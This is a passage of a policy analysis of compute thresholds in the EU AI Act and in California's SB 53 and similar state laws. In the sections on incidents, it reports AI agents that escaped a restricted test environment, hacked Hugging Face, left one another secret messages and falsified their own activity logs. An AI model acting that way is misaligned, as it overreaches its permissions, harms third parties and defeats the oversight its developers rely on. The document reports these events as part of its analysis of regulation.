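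There is also no sign that any provider has disputed its model's status. Neither the Commission's account of the first year nor its announcement of the start of enforcement mentions a provider that persuaded the Commission to exclude its model from the category. Perhaps nobody tried, or the Commission handled the arguments confidentially. Making the argument would be commercially awkward for a company such as OpenAI or Google, because the company would have to convince a regulator that its model was not among the best.

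Companies have held products back from Europe, but these decisions are evidence about the threshold only if the products were above it. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, barred companies based in the EU from using the models. Both released versions have 17 billion active parameters, and the one with more training data was trained on about 40 trillion tokens. Training it took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. Meta therefore had some other reason for the restriction, or was worried about European regulation in general.

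Some developers may have chosen a model's size to stay below 10^25 FLOP, but this is conjecture. They have a motive, because the duties last as long as the model is in use and cost more than filling in a form. For a small developer, compliance could cost a lot compared with training. But every developer also wants to spend less on chips, so a training total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not show whether the developer was avoiding the rules or saving money. A bunching analysis, which would check whether unusually many models fall just below the threshold, is not possible while the leading companies keep their compute figures secret.

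### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk and order a model off the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says it will use these powers when dialogue is not enough. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes a secure channel for whistleblowers, one of the checks on misreporting that Erben and colleagues had recommended, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel had only recently held its first meeting, so its alerts can have done little during the first year to make the Commission aware of models below the threshold.

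The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

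The Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is roughly one person per model that Epoch AI had counted above the threshold a year earlier.

A different threshold would not have helped with the most serious incident of the summer, in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, says the incident therefore fell into a murky area for enforcement. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had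 learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

The exemption does not apply if a company uses the model internally for work that is essential to a service it sells, or that affects the rights of people in the EU, because the Commission then considers the model to be on the market. The Commission also expects developers to notify it before training ends if they intend to release the model in Europe. But a laboratory that trains a model purely for its own research can pass 10^25 FLOP without any obligation to the Commission.

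The EU relaxed other parts of the AI Act in 2026 through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendments postponed the rules on "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's press release. Those rules concern particular uses of AI and do not depend on training compute. The duty to notify remains, and providers still have two weeks after a model meets the compute threshold, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which is based on the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on the original date.

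## California's SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it

California adopted the federal threshold of 10^26 operations eight months after President Trump revoked the executive order that set it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Unlike the federal order, it has a second threshold, based on a company's revenue, and it makes companies publish much of what they report. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

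### Two thresholds and two sets of duties

SB 53 applies its compute threshold to the model, defining a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Companies therefore have to add up the compute from separate runs on the same model, a point the 2024 federal proposal had left unclear. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold.

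The revenue threshold applies to the company. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table lists the duties of both groups, based on an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) from shortly before the bill became law.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Additional duties of large ones |
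|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish one and follow it, review it yearly, and publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Report on releasing a model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incidents | Tell the state within 15 days, or a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
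| Internal use of models | None | Send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | Do not retaliate against covered employees | Run an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to whoever used it |
| False statements | Do not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk | Do not mislead anyone about compliance with the framework |

The Act's main requirement is the framework, in which a company explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it would then apply and how it protects the model's weights. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The Act sets no minimum safety standard, but companies are legally required to follow the standards they choose for themselves.

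Only large developers face fines under SB 53. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from them for each violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue, which would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford the paperwork, but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. Clark estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $104 million, so investors could fund a frontier model at a company with no revenue. That company would have to publish the languages its model supports, but not whether it had tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons. The law also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that grew from $400 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as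 large until January 2028.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which models the law covers. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, cited estimates that a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Brookings wrote that no current model did. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 3 supports Carnegie, but developers do not have to state training compute in their transparency reports, so the reports cannot settle such disagreements. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that most of its 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 operations.

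Legislators may also have had more models in mind than the law covers. The Assembly committee's analysis lists R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example of a modern frontier model, yet the Carnegie Endowment notes that the threshold excludes even DeepSeek's later models. In US government tests, those later models were far easier to hijack or to prompt into ignoring their safeguards than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

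### Bargaining over the numbers

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 1047 had both a compute and a cost condition. According to an earlier analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics argued that its threshold would become obsolete unless regulators could add other measures. They said it might eventually cover routine models and miss smaller, more efficient ones with worrying abilities.

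After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In their final report, published in June 2025, they considered whom a law should cover. They advised against relying on general features of a company, such as its number of employees, because a small firm can build a powerful model and a large one may have only begun to use AI. They preferred compute to other measures of cost, but recommended combining it with something else for most purposes. They saw the results of risk tests and a model's observed effects as promising triggers, but harder to use in practice. They also wanted a way to update whatever threshold the legislature chose.

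In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to carry out the experts' recommendations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The revenue threshold came from an Assembly committee. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the threshold, then $100 million, was meant to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

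The legislature combined compute with another measure, but a company has to pass both thresholds before the main duties apply, so the second measure can only reduce coverage. To cover an efficient model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the law would have needed a separate criterion that applies regardless of compute, such as dangerous test results.

The final amendments, printed on 5 September 2025, weakened the bill in several other ways. The committee said they were meant to address opponents' concerns.

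| Provision | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of a "large" developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
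| Assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential |

The committee gave no calculation to support the $500 million figure, and the change may have affected few companies. For a company with annual revenue between $100 million and $500 million, a single training run at Clark's price would have cost from a fifth to all of that revenue. Only a company with generous investors could have paid for such a run, though several AI companies have such investors.

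The loss of the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions probably matters more. The Department of Technology instead has to review them every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027, and can only recommend changes. If it concludes that 10^26 is too high, the threshold will change only if the legislature passes another law and the governor signs it. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the EU's threshold by a delegated act.

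Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. But the industry was divided, with Anthropic supporting the bill and the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposing it. The committee acknowledged that some groups may not have had time to reconsider their positions after the late amendments.

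A second article, Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), criticises the narrowing of the whistleblower rules. The Act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who discovered a serious danger would have to rely on California's general labour law, which protects employees who report a violation of the law. Many dangers would not involve a violation, so that engineer could still be unprotected.

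### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which had different triggers from SB 53, before SB 53 became law. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill's triggers included training costs of about $100 million as well as the threshold of 10^26 operations, and it covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build. The $5 million provision targeted models distilled from larger ones, which a threshold based only on a model's own compute can miss. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* gives the proposed penalties as $10 million to $30 million per violation.

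Legislators agreed to change most of this before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025. The amended law largely follows California's, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

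Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, in mid-2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical. The main difference is that Illinois requires independent audits of large developers, the requirement that California had dropped. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that New York's law has no whistleblower rules, while employees in Illinois can also use a state hotline. Illinois and California both require an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, although the firm counts this as another Illinois advance on California.

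OpenAI has endorsed this convergence, which it calls "reverse federalism", as a way for similar state laws to serve as a national standard. KPMG (2026) also thinks they could become one in practice, but warns that the federal government may challenge some state AI laws under Executive Order 14365. Uniform laws are cheaper to comply with, but they also repeat any mistakes in the original law. A serious mistake in the definition of a reportable incident came to light in the summer of 2026.

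### New frameworks and old promises

Most of the companies likely to be covered had safety frameworks before California required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies as of December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The earliest policy dated from September 2023. Several companies also published "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities and test results. SB 53 lets a developer use a system card as its transparency report.

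Anthropic nevertheless wrote a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. Anthropic said that much of the content "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years", and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic had said that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other developers already did. The company probably would not have written the framework without the law, but by its own account the law changed little about how it assessed models.

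According to the news site TensorFeed, OpenAI made the same division in May 2026, when it added a Frontier Governance Framework to its voluntary Preparedness Framework. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

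The timing suggests that regulation led companies to write more, but it doesn't show which law was responsible. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers under the EU AI Act in August. Anthropic uses the same compliance framework for both laws. A comparison with similar companies that neither law covers might separate the effects, but hardly any such companies exist, since developers of leading models usually sell them in both California and Europe.

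Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition increased. In February 2026 it rewrote its own voluntary policy, and the Future of Life Institute urged it to reverse some of the changes. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argued that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow, but raised the concern that competitors would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. SB 53 did not prevent the rewrite, because the binding document was the company's compliance framework, not its voluntary policy. A company can weaken its framework too, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. That requirement makes a retreat more visible, which may discourage some companies.

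The law is more likely to have produced the confidential summaries of internal risks, because developers previously had no duty to send them to a state agency. The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies have sent them or whether they contain anything useful. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

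### The complaint about OpenAI's coding model

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation of a violation less than six weeks after the law took effect (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The group argued that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that the company appeared not to have done so.

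OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently over long periods. Based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts, the company had concluded that the model could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

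The dispute shows a disadvantage of enforcing standards that companies write themselves. Precise promises are easier to enforce, so cautious companies have a reason to make vague ones. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the law only requires a company to choose its own voluntary plan, describe it honestly and not violate it.

The Midas Project could have made the same criticism in 2025, but OpenAI would have risked only embarrassment. Under SB 53, if OpenAI broke its promise, it may also have broken the law. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no penalty is publicly known. OpenAI wrote a separate compliance framework three months later. It may have been responding to the complaint, but it may equally have been preparing for European enforcement.

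### An incident below the reporting threshold

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much larger test. OpenAI had been evaluating how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and the models broke out of the test environment to steal the answers. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 of the AI agents running on these models found a shared message board, and some 700 joined the attack.

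California law required incident reporting, but officials decided that the requirement did not apply to the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He meant the threshold for the severity of an incident, not the one for compute.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm:

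- theft, alteration or unauthorised use of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

The fourth requires no injury. It applies only if a model uses deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena (2026) assessed these conditions soon after the attack in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the test condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. They were unsure whether the models had deceived anyone, and considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy.

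Stronger evidence of deception emerged in late August, after Snow had given his opinion, when two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation. They found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. The last condition is still a problem, because someone has to judge how much an incident has raised the risk of catastrophe before knowing whether to report it. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce the information needed for that judgement.

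The public learned of the attack anyway. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI disclosed its own role five days later. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar escapes by their models, which did not trigger the law either. SB 53 did not cause any of these disclosures. OpenAI's, at least, was probably less voluntary than it looks, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

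Officials might not have learned much more from a mandatory report. It must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep. METR and Redwood could investigate only with OpenAI's permission and on its terms. They examined 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May.

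Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The vetoed bill would also have required yearly audits, which could have entitled outsiders to information they had to negotiate for in 2026. It is less clear whether auditors would have noticed the insecure test environment in time.

Nobody outside the government knows how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries from January 2027. If the first summary contains no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether nothing serious happened, the law's definition of an incident was too narrow, or companies failed to report.

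The attack led Attorney General Rob Bonta to open a formal investigation in August and serve a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta would probably have investigated without SB 53, since prosecutors in states with no comparable law also put pressure on OpenAI. In a multistate letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) criticised the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated.

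OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047. After the attack, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53.

### Two judgements of the first year

Two think tanks reviewed the state laws in autumn 2026, and both approved of starting with transparency. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It also argues that a legal duty of transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. The Codex dispute partly supports this argument, since OpenAI had to justify its conduct under its own written policy, but it also showed how much discretion a vague policy leaves the developer.

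The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, puts more weight on verification. It describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws while companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. By that standard the first year was disappointing, because the law did not require anyone to report the most serious incident. Carnegie calls the law a "critical first step" but wants California to improve its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Some contributors now have a direct interest in the outcome, because one has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another works for Anthropic.

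California legislators are already reconsidering the law. In December 2026 they introduced AB 1, which would build on SB 53, and SB 27, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *RTFB* as a far more aggressive attempt to slow AI development.

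## Frontier models trained with less compute than the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, in many cases "considerably less". Some of these models had advanced the frontier at release. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute they took to train. In 2023 every publicly known model had been trained with less compute than the American threshold, and three years later that was still true of some of the most capable models in the world.

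Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, accepted that publishing these figures put the company at a competitive disadvantage but thought the matter too important to keep secret, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Kaplan's use of "most" implies that at least one of the year's models took more than 10^26 operations. Most of a company's releases may be small, cheap models that nobody expected to reach the threshold. Kaplan's more informative claim is that some frontier models also fell below it, though he did not say which. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute as a hobby on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above the threshold and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below it. He was replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which relays a clarification from McCandlish that the totals include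 reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, so the figures are not low merely because Anthropic left those stages out.

The disclosure also does not cover other developers. McCandlish said Anthropic does not know its competitors' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. A model trained with less than 10^26 operations can still exceed the European threshold, as Llama 3.1 405B does.

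### What a model below the threshold escapes

SB 53 applies to a company once it has trained, or started to train, a single model using more than 10^26 operations, under the definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. But most of the duties cover only models above that threshold.

Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and later trains a better one, from scratch, with 8 × 10^25. The first model makes the company a large frontier developer, so it still has the duties that SB 53 places on the company itself, such as having a safety framework and a whistleblower channel. But the framework does not have to cover the better model, and the company can release that model without a transparency report. The company also does not have to send the state a summary of the risks of using the better model internally,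 because the California Legislature limited those summaries to frontier models. Nor would it have to report the better model escaping its control, because SB 53 defines critical safety incidents in terms of frontier models. A company that had trained only the better model would have no duties under SB 53.

In practice, a company may apply its framework to every model it releases, including those below the threshold, and Anthropic has commercial and European regulatory reasons to do so. Covering those smaller models would be voluntary under California law, so the state could not fine the company for stopping.

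McCandlish also said that reliance on the compute threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in unregulated. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials instead cited the severity threshold. The training compute of the OpenAI models involved is not public, but if it was below 10^26 operations, both thresholds would have excluded the attack.

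### Estimating compute from outside

On 30 November, four days before the disclosure, former Trump administration AI adviser David Sacks said leading models took roughly 10^27 operations to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Most of the year's Claude models took less than a tenth of that. Sacks may have been right about other companies' models, but nobody outside those companies could check.

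Nesov's error is more instructive because the reasoning is public. Nesov had estimated that the first Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the estimated hardware, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000, and concluded that Anthropic had probably used 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and the law counts operations equally regardless of precision. The two corrections divide the estimate by four, to about 7.5 × 10^25. So even someone who knew exactly how many chips a company had used, and for how long, could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold if they didn't know the precision.

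This makes it very hard to measure compliance with SB 53. If a company releases a powerful model without a report, outsiders cannot tell whether the company broke the law or was exempt. Published counts of the models above each threshold are based partly on estimates like Nesov's, and may also be too high.

### Why capability and training compute have come apart

The most general cause is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Kaplan says that it has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. An outside assessment, *My picture of the present in AI*, attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to it. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability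 after t years is:

C(t) = C(0) ÷ 6^t

The table applies this to a capability that would have taken 10^26 operations in 2023. The costs are based on Clark's price of $104 million for a run of that size and leave out any fall in the price of computing.

| Year | Operations needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^26 | $104 million |
| 2024 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $17 million |
| 2025 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $2.9 million |
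| 2026 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $0.5 million |

The capability falls below the European threshold after about fifteen months. By 2026 it is within reach of a well-funded university department.

The example assumes that the rate is constant, that every developer has the new methods, and that they work equally well for large and small models. The last assumption is doubtful because many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). A method that quadruples efficiency at 10^25 operations might improve it by only 10% at 10^20. The true figure for 2026 is therefore probably higher than 4.6 × 10^23. If efficiency only tripled each year, the figure would be 3.7 × 10^24, which is still below the European threshold.

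Other estimates are much higher. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates a sixtyfold yearly gain from how quickly later developers reproduce a capability with less compute. Over three years, that rate would reduce 10^26 operations to under 5 × 10^20, or less than three weeks' work for a single A100 at full speed, which is hard to believe. A commenter objects that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. The objection is fair if the number is meant to measure progress by the best developers, but the speed of catching up matters more to a regulator because it determines how soon somebody can reproduce a dangerous capability below the threshold.

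Epoch AI argues in a 2025 analysis, written with staff from Google DeepMind, that it is no longer enough for governments to lower the threshold as pre-training improves, because developers also now spend much more compute on reasoning training. In this training, a model practises difficult problems and learns to work through them at length.

Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on top of it:

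| Test | GPT-4o | o1 (high setting) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5, hard competition problems | 50% | 95% |

o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Epoch AI thinks the same amount of extra pre-training would have made almost no difference. Part of o1's gain over GPT-4o came from generating longer reasoning before it answered, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of training. That effect is clearer in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that took a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

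A compute threshold counts pre-training and reasoning-training operations equally. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 0.9 × 10^25 of reasoning training would fall just below a 10^26 threshold, but could be far more capable than a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations of pre-training alone.

Distillation also saves compute. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of the performance of its larger teacher with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^26 operations, the student would take 3 × 10^24 and fall below both the American and European thresholds. That ratio comes from a very small model by today's standards, but Meta used distillation for its Llama 4 models, and Epoch AI describes the technique as increasingly standard at the leading laboratories. The usual count leaves out the compute used to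 train the teacher, even though most of what the student learns depends on it.

Synthetic data passes on ability in a similar way. Microsoft used GPT-4o to write much of the training text for its phi-4 model, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4. Epoch AI considers this an extreme case. Even the EU's rule, which counts the compute used to generate synthetic text, leaves out the compute used to train the model that wrote it. Developers now use models to generate more than text. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, had models build whole practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking schemes.

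Finally, a model can do more after training if its user gives it tools or more time to compute an answer. Anthropic's Claude Code makes the underlying model much better at programming by giving it access to outside tools and databases, and OpenAI's o3 scores considerably higher with tools than without. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that spending 100 to 1,000 times more computation than is optimal on each answer usually reduces the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. A developer could then get the performance of a model trained with 10^27 operations from one trained with 10^25. This would be ruinously expensive for a company that answers millions of questions a day, but someone who wanted one dangerous answer would only have to pay for it once.

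### Hooker's objection and the case for a filter

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in detail against compute thresholds in 2024. She pointed out that the relationship between compute and performance has kept changing, and that smaller models have repeatedly overtaken much larger ones within a year or two. A fixed threshold therefore reflects how good the methods were when legislators chose it. She also objected that thresholds ignore improvements made outside training, and that governments had not shown that risk rises sharply at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

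The scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which combine many benchmarks into one index, mostly support the historical part. Falcon-180B, released in September 2023, scores 111. Llama 3 8B, released seven months later with less than a twentieth as many parameters, scores 117, although the index is imprecise for models this old. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on over four times as much text, so by the 6 × N × D formula its training took about a fifth as many operations as Falcon's.

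In that example, small models overtook older large ones. Since 2024, developers have also reached the frontier itself with less compute, which is worse for the thresholds. DeepSeek's R1, trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, scores 139, about the same as Grok 3, which came out a month later and used more than 10^26. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-4.5 scores 137. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that these were early examples of something common.

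Defenders of compute thresholds can still cite the largest models. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing first where developers use the most compute, which may be enough for a threshold to work as a first filter. If Nesov's guess is right, Anthropic's strongest models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nesov also notes that efficient methods do not remove the need for compute. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods have since tripled efficiency, an equally capable model would still take 10^26.

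However, a larger training run does not guarantee a better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

The strength of the defence depends on the law's purpose. If a government wants early warning, examining the first model with a dangerous ability may be enough, and that model will often be very large. If it wants safeguards on every model with that ability, the threshold soon fails. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, an ability that first appears at 3 × 10^26 operations takes less than 10^26 about seven months later. SB 53 requires safety documents for each frontier model, which fits the second aim better than the first.

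Kaplan's disclosure is about exactly the models a reporting threshold should cover, so it is strong evidence against setting the threshold at 10^26. It is much weaker evidence against 10^25, because nobody has shown that leading models are trained with less compute than that.

### Gaps in the legal definitions

While Biden's order was still in force, Pistillo and Villalobos examined four ways to make a model more capable without increasing the compute counted toward the threshold. They wanted to fix compute thresholds and proposed a remedy for each of the four.

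| Technique | Gap | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Biden's order did not say whether it counted | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | Neither the order nor the EU Act clearly covered students of teachers below the threshold | Assume a compute saving of up to tenfold |
| Expanding a trained model with more parameters | A developer could stay below the threshold both before and after | Assume a saving of 20–76% |
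| Extra computation for each answer | Neither law counted it | Take it into account when calculating the threshold |

Later rules have closed some of these gaps. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, however little compute they use. This is safer than the 15% rule, which was based on evidence that fine-tuning led to a statistically significant improvement of about 2% once it used 14.4% of the original compute. The reasoning training behind o1 probably used less than 10%, so a regulator following the 15% rule might have ignored one of the largest improvements of 2024. Neither California nor the EU has closed the gap for distillation.

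The remedies for reuse and expansion would require a regulator to adjust the developer's compute total. If a developer distilled a model with 2 × 10^24 operations, a tenfold allowance would raise the total to 2 × 10^25 and bring the model under the EU's stricter rules. Expansion is harder to handle because estimates of the compute it saves vary so widely. A model that took 5 × 10^24 operations would count as 6.3 × 10^24 if the saving was 20%, and as 2.1 × 10^25 if it was 76%. The regulator's choice of percentage would determine whether the stricter rules applied, and the developer would have good grounds to contest that choice. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

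Computation during use is the hardest of the four to account for, because the developer cannot know before release how long users will run a model on a task or which tools they will attach. A regulator could assume a generous amount for every model, but that would have much the same effect as lowering the threshold.

A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. A model that reached this performance with less compute, because of better algorithms, would still have been covered. This provision would have been harder to apply before training than a compute threshold, because there is no model to test yet. The legislature replaced it with the cost condition before passing the bill, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

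### Efficiency or avoidance

Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's warning that the EU's threshold encourages companies to "optimize models to fall under the threshold" without making them less dangerous. There is no public evidence that any leading developer has done this, and efficiency is enough to explain the publicly known cases.

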